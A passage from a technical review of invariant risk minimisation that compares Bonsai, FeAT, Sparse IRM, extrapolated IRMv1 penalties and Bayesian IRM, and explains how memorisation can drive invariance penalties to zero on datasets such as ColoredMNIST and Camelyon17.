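Chen and colleagues did not reproduce the gain when they reran Bonsai in 2023. With ERM as the final training method, they report 74.0 ± 5.3% with Bonsai and 74.3 ± 6.0% without it, over ten seeds. Their ERM baseline was almost 8 points higher than the one in the table, which left less room for improvement. They also chose settings using the validation hospital. Zhang and colleagues obtained 74.7% for unfrozen Bonsai when they chose settings the same way, so a difference in freezing might explain much of the disagreement.

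### FeAT: adding features without starting again

Each Bonsai round starts from random weights, and the result depends on how well the final distillation preserves what the separate models learned. Chen and colleagues designed Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) to avoid both steps. It keeps one featurizer throughout and adds features to it:

1. Train the featurizer and a first linear head on all the training data.
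2. Put the examples that the model gets right in a retention set and those it gets wrong in an augmentation set. Save the head.
3. Attach a new random head. Train it and the featurizer to reduce the worst loss over the augmentation sets, with an added term that keeps the saved heads accurate on their retention sets.
4. Split the data again and repeat, until a new round either fails to learn or damages the older features.
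5. Average the heads to form the starting classifier, then apply the penalty.

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the augmentation and retention sets from round $i$, let $A_0$ be the whole training set, and let $L_S$ be the average loss on a set $S$. In round $k$, the loss is

$$\max_{0 \le i < k} L_{A_i}(w_k \circ \Phi) \;+\; \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} L_{B_i}(w_i \circ \Phi)$$

The first term trains the featurizer to learn new features, while the second makes it retain the old ones, because the saved heads $w_i$ no longer change. If the featurizer lost the colour feature, for example, the first head would start to fail on examples it used to get right. The retention weight $\rho$ was 0.01 on ColoredMNIST and between 0.01 and 10 on the WILDS datasets.

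Chen and colleagues used a lighter version in their experiments, which keeps only the latest sets and the latest saved head. In its published pseudocode, the new head trains only on misclassified examples. This is risky on ColoredMNIST, because if the first model predicts from colour, every misclassified example has the label opposite to the one its colour usually indicates. A head that reverses the colour rule would fit them all without using the digit. The full version prevents this by keeping the whole training set, $A_0$, in the maximum. The reported accuracies show that the network learned the digit, but it is safer to keep $A_0$ when reimplementing the lighter version.

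On both versions of ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues froze the features and compared the two methods:

| Method | Standard, Bonsai (%) | Standard, FeAT (%) | Stronger digit, Bonsai (%) | Stronger digit, FeAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 70.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| V-REx | 70.3 | 70.8 | 82.6 | 84.7 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| IGA | 70.2 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| CLOvE | 65.6 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
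| No penalty | 11.2 | 17.3 | 71.0 | 76.1 |

The two methods perform nearly equally on the standard task. FeAT has a larger advantage on the other task, partly because Chen and colleagues ran FeAT for three rounds there and Bonsai for two.

FeAT with ordinary ERM as the final step clearly beat plain ERM on only one of six WILDS datasets, CivilComments. The measures below are the same as in the last-layer experiments. For RxRx1, where the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, the measure is average accuracy.

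| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then IRMv1 | Bonsai, then ERM | FeAT, then ERM | FeAT, then IRMv1 | FeAT, then V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.5 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 33.5 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 51.1 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
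| RxRx1 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 | 30.0 | 30.6 |

The 3.5-point gain on Camelyon17 is smaller than the spread between ERM seeds. Bonsai did worse than plain ERM on FMoW, Amazon and RxRx1, so pretraining for many features can also reduce performance. The six-point drop on RxRx1 may be partly due to the smaller batches that Chen and colleagues had to use to fit Bonsai in memory.

### Other ways to get rich features

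A simpler approach is to train the same network several times and combine the features. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) changed only the random seed between runs and concatenated the features of all the networks. They proved that, under ideal optimisation, combining the features gives a linear classifier no advantage on the training distribution. The proof does not extend to other distributions, where one network may have kept a useful feature that another dropped.

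On Camelyon17, ERM scored 74.3 ± 8.0% on the frozen features of two networks, 75.0 ± 2.7% on those of five and 76.5 ± 0.5% on those of twenty. Two-round Bonsai scored higher, at 78.2%, but with a much larger spread than ERM on twenty networks. V-REx on the same twenty networks scored 76.4%, again no better than ERM. Distilling the twenty into one network lowered the score to 73.2%.

Training one larger network is less effective than training several networks separately and combining their features. Zhang and Bottou trained four ResNet-50 networks separately on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A linear classifier on their combined features reached 46.6% accuracy on a dataset of plant and animal species, compared with 41.9% when the same four networks were trained jointly as one model. The jointly trained models relied mostly on one component, while the others learned much weaker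 features.

Ordinary training also discards features that do not improve its objective. In another experiment by Zhang and Bottou, mild weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they reused the frozen features on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy was 29.2% with weight decay and 49.7% without it. A checkpoint chosen for its validation accuracy can therefore have worse features for a new task.

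Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, start from one large pretrained model instead of several networks. During fine-tuning, they randomly mask more than 90% of the units in the representation. With so few units present at any step, the classifier cannot depend on a handful of strong features, so training favours using many. This should help preserve features the model already has, but it finds missing ones less directly than training on the worst group does.

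Large pretrained models may already contain the features a task needs, but fine-tuning can damage those features. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) tested a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning the model on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects, reduced its accuracy on sketches from 26.2% to 18.3%. Fine-tuning it on artistic renditions raised that accuracy to 42.7%, so the effect depends on the fine-tuning data. These experiments did not use invariance penalties.

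Zhang and Bottou's 2022 experiments suggest a way to limit the damage when several pretrained networks are available. Fine-tuning the joined networks as a single model performed poorly. It worked much better to fine-tune each network separately, freeze and join their features, and train a new linear classifier on them. The same approach improved large vision transformers, so rich features were still useful at that scale.

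### What the penalty adds to rich features

Once the features are rich, ERM does as well as any penalty on Camelyon17, but the synthetic tasks show that a penalty can still be needed. On the same frozen Bonsai features, V-REx beat ERM by 34 points on ColoredMNIST and by 12 on the inverse version. The rich features made the digit available, but ERM still gave too much weight to colour.

The penalty-free models inside FeAT can score well on the test environment, but only in some rounds. On the standard task, the second-round model scored 70.6%, as good as IRMv1 on the final features. On the task with the stronger digit, the second-round model scored only 17.3%, while the third-round model scored 85.4%. Without the penalty, a user would have to know which round to pick, and training accuracy does not reveal it. IRMv1 and V-REx removed the need to pick a round and scored well on both tasks using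 the same combined features, although their settings also needed tuning.

The evidence from natural data is much weaker. With FeAT features, IRMv1 and V-REx improved on ERM by 2 to 3 points on CivilComments and by about 1 point on FMoW and iWildCam. Three seeds per dataset are too few to establish differences of this size. The penalties brought no improvement on Amazon or RxRx1.

CivilComments is the only natural dataset on which a penalty made a large difference. With ordinary ERM features, IRMv1 raised worst-group accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8%, and V-REx raised it to 69.0%. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and has no invariance penalty, reached 69.5%. Such similar scores suggest a shared cause, perhaps the use of group labels during training, rather than invariance in particular. FeAT with ERM did almost as well (68.1%) without a penalty.

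ERM can benefit from rich features because it spreads its weight over them. Suppose ten equally useful features each add 1 to the logit for a tumour, and three of them reverse at a new hospital. The logit falls from 10 to 4, but the prediction is still correct. A network that had learned only one of the three reversed features would be wrong. This protection fails on ColoredMNIST, which has only two features, because the spurious one is stronger.

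A 2026 theory by Wang and colleagues helps to explain when a penalty can do more than this. For one class of penalties, which includes Fishr, their simple model gives the final weight of a sufficiently predictive feature as

$$|\beta| = \frac{|a| - \mu}{m + \lambda\gamma}$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\mu$ is the weight decay, $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature's relation to the label varies between the training environments. An invariant feature has $\gamma = 0$ and keeps its full weight at any λ. The weight of a spurious feature shrinks as λ rises but never reaches zero. Another class of penalties, which includes IGA, can bring it to zero at a finite λ.

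If a feature is equally reliable at all three training hospitals, its $\gamma$ is zero and the penalty has no effect on it, even if the feature fails at a fourth hospital. This may have happened on Camelyon17. Or the last layer may have fitted the training images so well that the penalties were close to zero whatever features it used. The published accuracies are consistent with both explanations. Wang and colleagues did not test the theory on rich pretrained features.

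*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) states that IRM generalises poorly to new domains in theory and in practice, but it cites earlier work for this and does not isolate the effect of the starting features. The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues (2022) and Chen and colleagues (2023) examine that effect more directly. They suggest training ERM on the frozen rich features first, over several seeds, and adopting a penalty only if it beats that baseline. This comparison takes little compute because only the last layer changes.

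### Cost and the number of rounds

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of each method on V100 graphics cards:

| Method | Camelyon17, training time | Camelyon17, memory used | CivilComments, training time | CivilComments, memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56 minutes | 23% | 24.2 hours | 36% |
| FeAT | 101 minutes | 52% | 28.2 hours | 56% |
| Bonsai | 215 minutes | 52% | 58.5 hours | 64% |

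Bonsai needs more compute with each round because each new model processes more groups at every step, and the distillation adds another training phase. The light version of FeAT processes only the latest sets, so its compute per step stops growing after the second round. Training twenty separate networks and joining them would take about 19 hours on Camelyon17 at 56 minutes per network, or less if they were trained in parallel. All twenty also have to run at prediction time.

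A third round lowered performance on Camelyon17 from 78.2% to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the third model's weaker features and to the distillation having to fit more features into a representation of the same size.

In the two-bit problem, a round can have no predictive feature left to learn. After one model that follows colour and one that follows the digit, there are four groups, according to whether each feature is right or wrong. Suppose the examples where colour is right get 22% of the weight, those where colour is wrong 45%, and those where the digit is wrong 33%. Under this weighting, neither bit nor any combination of the two predicts the label better than chance, so the worst-group loss of a third model cannot fall below 0.693. In a real run, a worst-group loss that stays at the constant predictor's level on held-out data would be a reason to discard the round,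 though neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this rule.

To decide when FeAT should stop on ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues add each new round's training accuracy to its accuracy on the retention set and reject the round if the sum is below 130%. On the standard task, the sum was 160% after the second round and 129% after the third, when test accuracy fell to 10.1%. On the task with the stronger digit, it was 134% after the third round, the best one, and 106% after the fourth. Only a threshold between about 129% and 134% would keep the best round and reject the next on both tasks, so there is little reason to expect 130% to suit other data. For the light version of FeAT, Chen and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on an OOD validation set or on the retention set.

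Bonsai users should also check how closely the distilled heads match their models' predictions. On Camelyon17, the heads matched on 97.4% of held-out images with a weight decay of 10⁻⁶, but on only 94.9% with a weight decay of 0.01, the value Zhang and colleagues used for ordinary training on this task. Test accuracy with ERM on the frozen features fell from 78.2 ± 2.6% to 75.2 ± 7.8%. Users can measure the match rate without test labels, so they can tune the distillation before training with any penalty.

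## Detecting a penalty that reaches zero because the network memorised the data

Even with the right features and a well-timed penalty, training can fail if the network is large enough to memorise its examples. If it fits every training label, the invariance penalty on those examples is near zero whatever features the network uses. When the penalty is near zero but the network still relies on spurious features, this is called penalty overfitting.

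### Why zero risk satisfies every penalty

*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proved that any network with zero risk in every training environment solves the IRM problem. The proof assumes a finite training set, a network that can fit it with zero risk and, for IRMv1, a differentiable risk. The loss must also be non-negative, as squared error and cross-entropy are.

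Take a featurizer $\bar\Phi$ and a classifier $\bar w$ whose risk on the training examples is zero in every environment.

- For IRM, no classifier can have a risk below zero, so $\bar w$ is optimal on these features in every environment at once. The constraint holds, and the sum of the risks is as low as it can be.
- For IRMv1, the risk is at its minimum at $\bar w$, so its derivative with respect to the classifier is zero. The risk and the penalty are then both zero, and neither can be negative.
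- For V-REx, all the risks equal zero, so their variance is zero.

The proof holds whatever $\bar\Phi$ extracts, so at every penalty weight λ, a network that combines colour with memorised details of individual images is as good a solution as one that uses shape.

### How much memorising it takes

In practice, training rarely reaches zero risk. Cross-entropy is positive at any finite logit, weight decay keeps the logits small, and a quarter of the labels in ColoredMNIST contradict the digit. When Lin and colleagues trained with IRMv1 on 10,000 images at the usual weight decay, the network ended at 86.4% training accuracy.

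The result still holds approximately when the risk is small. Lin and colleagues showed that if every risk is at most $\varepsilon$, the V-REx penalty is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, gave a similar bound for IRMv1. Let $g$ be the derivative of the risk $R^e$ with respect to the classifier, and let $L$ limit how fast that derivative can change. A step of length $|g|/L$ downhill lowers the risk by at least $g^2/2L$. Since the risk cannot fall below zero,

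$$g^2 \le 2L\,R^e$$

Neither bound explains a failure at 86% training accuracy, where the risk is not small. The two-bit version of ColoredMNIST suggests how such a failure can happen. Suppose a network follows colour, which is right on 90% of the images in one environment and 80% in the other. Each environment has 25,000 images, so colour is wrong on 5,000 in the second. If the network memorises half of those 5,000, it is right on 90% of the training images in both environments. If its logits also have magnitude ln 9, or about 2.20, its confidence is 90% too, and the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are exactly zero.

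This network has memorised only 5% of its training images, which would be 500 images in a training set of 10,000. Its risk is 0.325, against 0.562 for the best predictor that uses the digit, so its total loss is lower at every λ. On new images it predicts from colour, and its accuracy is 10% when the colours reverse. The networks that Zhang and colleagues started from shape may have found a similar solution when they drifted towards colour under very large penalty weights.

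### Measurements on ColoredMNIST

Lin and colleagues measured reliance on colour directly by swapping the colour of each test image and counting how often the prediction changed. The score is 0% for a network that uses only shape and 100% for one that uses only colour.

The first networks were trained with ERM, and the V-REx penalty was recorded but not applied. The penalty rose as the network learned colour, then fell to zero as the network memorised its training images. At that point, 60 to 70% of the test predictions still changed with colour. The penalty reached zero sooner in wider networks and with less data. The IRMv1 penalty behaved in the same way, and 70 to 80% of predictions still changed with colour when it reached zero.

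Applying the penalty reduced the problem but did not remove it. With 10,000 or 20,000 images, the training penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx again decayed to zero, while 20 to 40% of predictions still depended on colour. Lin and colleagues then varied the amount of data, using networks with 390 hidden units per layer, a λ of 10,000 from step 200 and the accuracy at the last of 1,500 steps:

| Training images | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | V-REx (%) | Network without colour (%) |
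|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 67.0 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 64.2 |

A network trained without colour lost only 8 points when the training set shrank from 50,000 to 5,000 images, so the smaller sets still contained enough information to learn shape. IRMv1 lost 41 points and V-REx lost 37.

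Memorisation may not account for all of that loss. Lin and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with two invariant and two spurious inputs. When they cut the data from 5,000 examples to 500, the test error of IRMv1 rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while the error of a model without the spurious inputs stayed near 1. A linear model with so few weights cannot memorise 500 noisy examples, so small samples also hurt by making the penalty a noisy estimate of the true violation.

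The effect of width is better evidence for memorisation because the data stay the same. With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units lowered V-REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%.

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that very narrow networks also do badly. With 50,000 images, IRMv1 scored 59.8% at 64 units, 68.5% at 160 and 60.2% at 640. Exact figures depend on the training recipe. At 390 units and 20,000 images, IRMv1 scored 58.7% in the first study and 47.3% in the second, even though the studies had two researchers in common.

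### When no rule that fits the data can be invariant

Many networks have zero risk, and the proposition by Lin and colleagues leaves open whether a better training rule could choose one that ignores the spurious feature. *Malign Overfitting* rules this out for a family of linear problems.

In these problems, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input in environment $e$ is

$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta_e\,\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

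The vector $\mu_c$ is the invariant signal, $\mu_s$ is a spurious signal perpendicular to it, and the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The number $\theta_e$ lies between −1 and 1 and changes with the environment. There are two training environments and far more input dimensions than training examples. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error rate over all values of $\theta$ from −1 to 1.

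The theorem sets $\theta = 1$ in the first environment and requires that $\theta$ not be too negative in the second. For suitable signal strengths, noise and dimension, three statements then hold together, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-stage method learns a classifier whose robust error is below any target chosen in advance.
2. A very simple rule, the average of $y\,x$ over the training examples, classifies every training example correctly with a positive margin.
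3. Any rule whose classifier separates the training examples by a chosen margin, however small, has a robust error of at least 50%.

The directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, so the training data give no information about their components outside the span of the examples. The useful part of a classifier is therefore a weighted sum $\sum_i \beta_i\, y_i\, x_i$. In high dimensions the examples are almost perpendicular, so the margin on example $i$ depends mainly on its own weight $\beta_i$. To separate the data, a classifier therefore needs positive weights on essentially all the examples.

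Now let $\theta$ be 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The classifier's spurious component is proportional to the sum of the weights in the first environment. These weights are positive, so the component cannot be zero. If $\mu_s$ is sufficiently stronger than $\mu_c$, the spurious component outweighs the invariant one, and the two cancel at some $\theta$ between −1 and 0, where the classifier is no better than guessing.

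With high probability, $\mu_c$ is an invariant classifier that separates the training data, but the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other classifiers that separate them.

The theorem in *Malign Overfitting* is stronger than the proposition by Lin and colleagues, but it covers fewer cases. The proposition applies to any architecture and shows that the training objective does not distinguish good memorising networks from bad ones. It does not show which kind training will find. The theorem applies to every learning rule that separates the data, whatever penalty the rule uses, but only for linear classifiers and particular parameter values. It does not show that every large network must fail.

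Simulations with 800 examples in one environment and 100 in the other matched the theory. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods had clearly better robust accuracy than ERM. As the dimension grew, all five methods began to fit the training data perfectly, and their robust accuracy fell to about ERM's level.

### Applying the penalty to held-out data

The two-stage method avoids the problem by limiting what the penalty can act on:

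1. Split the data from each environment in half.
2. On the first half, fit a separate classifier $w_1$ or $w_2$ for each environment, with no penalty. These may fit their data perfectly.
3. On the second half, choose two numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$ and combine the classifiers as $v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2$. Fit the labels as well as possible, subject to the invariance constraint.

The analysis requires the average output on examples with label +1 to be equal in both environments. With unlimited data, this constraint means $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2 = 0$, which cancels the spurious signal exactly. Two numbers cannot memorise thousands of examples, so the constraint measures a real difference between environments.

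The cancellation greatly lowers the signal-to-noise ratio when the environments are similar. If $\theta$ is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, the weights are −0.75 and 1. The subtraction leaves only a quarter of the invariant signal, while the combined estimation noise of the two classifiers is 1.25 times that of one. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore a fifth of a single classifier's, and only more data can make up for the loss.

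*Malign Overfitting* also reports a test on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The penalty targets the gap in false negative rate between backgrounds. With an ordinary linear classifier, it stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and fitted its training data. In the two-stage method, it reduced the gap by 20% on average at every model size. Both stages used the whole training set, so the benefit came from fitting only two numbers rather than from holding data out.

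If a user computes the penalty on separate images but sends its gradient through the whole deep network, those images become training data for the penalty, and the network can adjust its output on each one. Freezing the featurizer after the first stage and training only a small classifier on the second half is closer to the method the theorem supports.

### Making the network sparse

Zhou and colleagues instead restrict the network throughout training. They start with a linear model in which the invariant, spurious and random features together outnumber the training examples. Such a model can reach zero loss, and it can do so without using any invariant feature if the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples.

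Sparse IRM gives each weight in the featurizer a probability of being switched on. At each step, training samples a random mask from these probabilities, computes the IRMv1 or V-REx loss on the masked network, and updates both the weights and the probabilities. A limit on the sum of the probabilities keeps about half the weights. With 20,000 ColoredMNIST images, test accuracy no longer fell as the network grew:

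| Hidden units | IRMv1 (%) | Sparse IRMv1 (%) | V-REx (%) | Sparse V-REx (%) | Network without colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 55.6 | 64.7 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| 160 | 62.4 | 65.9 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.3 |
| 390 | 47.3 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| 640 | 36.8 | 68.5 | 47.4 | 70.5 | 71.6 |

Sparsity works only when combined with the penalty. With 50,000 images and 640 units, sparse ERM scored 23.5%, against 22.6% for ordinary ERM. Sparse IRM also learned different features from IRMv1. A small network trained to predict colour was right 89% of the time from the IRMv1 features, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, from the Sparse IRM features.

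The method also helped a ResNet-18, a much larger image network. On ColoredObject, which places objects on coloured backgrounds, it raised IRMv1's accuracy from 72.5% to 87.4%, close to the 87.9% of a network trained without the spurious feature. On CIFARMNIST, which joins a photograph to a digit that acts as the spurious feature, it raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.9%, still far below the 83.7% that was possible.

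Having fewer weights cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the 640-unit network is about 331,000 weights, more than the 305,000 in the full 390-unit network, which scored only 47.3% with IRMv1. The random masks may matter more, because it is hard to store individual images in weights that keep switching on and off. Zhou and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025), Du and Banerjee found that the proof behind Sparse IRM confused quantities measured on the sample with those of the whole distribution. Their corrected result for linear models still supports sparsity, because the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of invariant features but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

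They also proposed a simpler method that makes only the last layer sparse. After each gradient step it keeps a fixed number of the largest weights in that layer and sets the others to zero, a procedure known as iterative hard thresholding. On CIFARMNIST with a ResNet-18, the results were:

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Training time relative to ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9 | 100 |
| IRMv1 | 52.9 | 100 |
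| Sparse IRM with IRMv1 | 57.3 | 123 |
| IRMv1 with a sparse last layer | 62.4 | 104 |
| Network without the spurious feature | 77.9 | 99 |

These runs kept 88% of the weights. On a ten-class version of ColoredMNIST the order was reversed, with test accuracy of 65.2% for Sparse IRM and 63.0% for the sparse last layer. Sparse IRM's training accuracy there was 92.2%, against 70.8% for ordinary IRMv1, so it improved test accuracy while fitting the training data more closely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sparsity works by preventing memorisation.

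The theory for the last-layer method assumes fixed features. When the featurizer is also training, it can encode an entire memorised prediction in one feature, and a sparse last layer can keep that feature. The guarantee therefore applies better to a frozen representation than to a network trained end to end.

### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis change the penalty itself. IRMv1 averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Their version squares the gradient on each example first:

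$$J^e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\left(\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\ell(w \cdot \Phi(X), Y)\right)^2\right]$$

Because $J^e$ is a plain average over examples, its value on a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of its values on the individual environments, with the same weights as the mixture. The weights must add up to one, but some can be negative. On ColoredMNIST, weights of 2 on the second environment and −1 on the first represent an environment in which colour predicts the label correctly 70% of the time (2 × 80% − 90%), outside the range of the training data.

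One variant, mm-IRMv1, penalises the worst such mixture and limits how negative the weights may be. The other, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the $J^e$ across environments to their sum.

In the two-bit problem, a network can no longer bring the penalty to zero by memorising a small part of its data. The network that memorises 5% of its images has a $J^e$ of 0.434 in both environments, almost twice the digit predictor's 0.226. However, a network that fits every training example with high confidence still has a $J^e$ near zero, so this penalty doesn't detect complete memorisation either.

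The new penalty also has a drawback that IRMv1 does not. When labels are noisy, $J^e$ is positive even for the ideal digit predictor but zero for a constant predictor, so a large penalty weight shrinks the outputs. Only the variance term in v-IRMv1 is zero for the digit predictor.

With a ResNet-18 on ColoredMNIST, test accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 66.8% for mm-IRMv1 and 68.1% for v-IRMv1. Over the last 50 epochs, the ordinary IRMv1 penalty on the training data was near zero in the IRMv1 runs and higher in the mm-IRMv1 and v-IRMv1 runs. The lower training penalty therefore came with lower test accuracy, which is consistent with penalty overfitting.

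The gains on natural images were negligible. On PACS, which combines images from different sources, v-IRMv1 scored 75.9%, against 75.5% for IRMv1 and 76.7% for ERM. On VLCS, a dataset of the same kind, v-IRMv1 and IRMv1 both scored 58.4%, against 57.7% for ERM. The largest improvement came in a linear regression with two similar environments, where mm-IRMv1 reduced the error in the invariant weights by 72%. That model has only ten weights, so the result concerns environments that differ too little rather than memorisation.

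All these remedies change how the network trains. Lin and colleagues instead proposed computing the penalty from a distribution over classifiers rather than a single one.

### Comparing the penalty on training and held-out data

A user can detect penalty overfitting without data from the test environment. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that invariant learning penalties can also measure whether a finished model is invariant. For this, the penalty has to be computed on examples that the model has not memorised.

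1. Before training, set aside part of the data from every training environment, and never compute gradients on it.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the risks and the penalty on the held-out examples and on an equal number of training examples from the same environments.
3. Fit one number that multiplies all the logits so as to minimise the loss on the pooled held-out examples, then compute the held-out IRMv1 penalty again.

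The rescaling is necessary because memorisation makes a network overconfident on new data, and IRMv1 penalises overconfidence whatever its cause. The two-bit problem shows the difference:

| Network | Training risk | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, held-out | IRMv1, held-out and rescaled | V-REx, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, nothing memorised | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit, everything memorised | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 2.21 | 0 | 0 |
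| Colour, 5% memorised | 0.325 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.0075 | 0.012 |
| Colour, everything memorised | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.87 | 0.0075 | 0.09 |

The networks that memorise everything have logits of 6 in this example. Without rescaling, the one that uses the digit has the largest held-out penalty of any network, although it ignores colour. After rescaling, only the networks that follow colour have a positive penalty.

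If the training penalty is near zero but the held-out penalty is clearly positive after rescaling, this indicates penalty overfitting. If both are positive, the penalty is too weak or training has not finished. If both are near zero, the user still has to rule out a constant predictor, and checking the held-out risk is enough to do so.

The held-out set must be large enough that sampling noise isn't mistaken for a violation of invariance. With $n$ examples per environment, noise alone gives the digit predictor an average IRMv1 penalty of $0.226/n$. That is 0.0023 with 100 examples, almost a third of the penalty for a network that follows colour, but only 0.0002 with 1,000. Multiplying the gradients from two separate halves of the held-out examples, instead of squaring a single gradient, removes this bias.

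If someone knows the spurious feature and can edit it, the colour-swap measure is more direct. It needs no labels, and it shows how many predictions depend on the feature.

A low penalty on held-out data does not prove invariance. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a non-linear model that matches the best invariant predictor on almost all inputs from the training environments and the ERM solution everywhere else. Its IRMv1 penalty is tiny even with unlimited data, so held-out examples from the same environments would not expose it. In a new environment whose inputs lie far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like ERM. Lin and colleagues object that the model changes abruptly at the edge of the training data and that it is hard to verify whether real networks do the same. Comparing the training and held-out penalties can reveal memorisation, but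 the example still shows why this cannot replace a test on an environment not used in training.

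## Computing the penalty from a distribution over classifiers

A penalty based on one classifier can reach zero because that classifier happens to fit the training examples. To address this, Lin and colleagues proposed Bayesian invariant risk minimisation (BIRM) in 2022, which uses the distribution of classifiers that are plausible given the data. If the features are invariant, this distribution should be roughly the same in every environment and on the pooled data. BIRM penalises the featurizer when the distributions differ.

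### Prior, posterior and variational approximation

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about a quantity with a probability distribution. For a classifier with weights $w$, the prior $p_0(w)$ describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the labels in the data $D$, and its logarithm is minus the total cross-entropy. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to sum to one gives the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which describes which weights are plausible after seeing the data.

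In the two-bit version of ColoredMNIST, suppose a feature is +1 or −1 and the classifier multiplies it by one weight to get the logit. With 100 images per environment and a nearly flat prior, the posterior for the digit's weight is centred near 1.10 in both environments, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The posterior for the colour's weight is centred near 2.20 in one environment and 1.39 in the other, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.25. The two colour posteriors overlap, so 100 images per environment give only weak evidence that colour is spurious. With 10,000 images per environment, the standard deviations are ten times smaller and the overlap disappears.

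The exact posterior is usually too hard to compute for a classifier with many weights. Variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simple family. BIRM uses Gaussians with a separate mean and spread for each weight, and looks for the Gaussian $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term is the expected log likelihood, which measures how well classifiers drawn from $q$ fit the data on average. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the prior.

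### The objective

Let $q$ be the approximate posterior on the pooled data and $q^e$ the one for environment $e$, both computed on the features from $\Phi$. BIRM trains the featurizer to solve

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)] + \lambda \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)] - \mathbb{E}_{q^e}[\ln p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)] \Big) \Big\}$$

The term before λ rewards features that let the shared classifiers predict the labels. The bracket compares how well classifiers drawn from $q$ and from $q^e$ fit environment $e$. Those from $q^e$ normally fit better, so the bracket is normally negative, and λ multiplies the shortfall. If both distributions shrank to single points, the shortfall would be the excess risk that IRMv2 penalises.

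Lin and colleagues proved that if the features are invariant, the gap tends to zero as the amount of data grows. Their proof assumes that the features themselves have the same distribution in every environment, which IRM does not require. They did not prove the converse, that a zero gap implies invariant features.

### One training step

The algorithm repeats five operations:

1. Compute the features for a batch from each environment.
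2. Update the Gaussian $q$ on the pooled batches.
3. For each environment, copy $q$ and move its mean by one gradient step that improves the fit to that environment. The result is $q^e$.
4. Draw classifiers from $q$ and from each $q^e$, using the same random noise for all of them, and average the log likelihoods to estimate the objective.
5. Update the featurizer from the gradient of that estimate.

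The single gradient step in operation 3 avoids fitting a new posterior for every environment at every step. It is reasonable when $q$ and $q^e$ are close, as they should be once the features are nearly invariant. The published formula subtracts the gradient of the log likelihood, which would make the fit worse, so a reimplementation should add the gradient instead. The step size should also be small enough, since a full step on a log likelihood summed over thousands of examples would overshoot.

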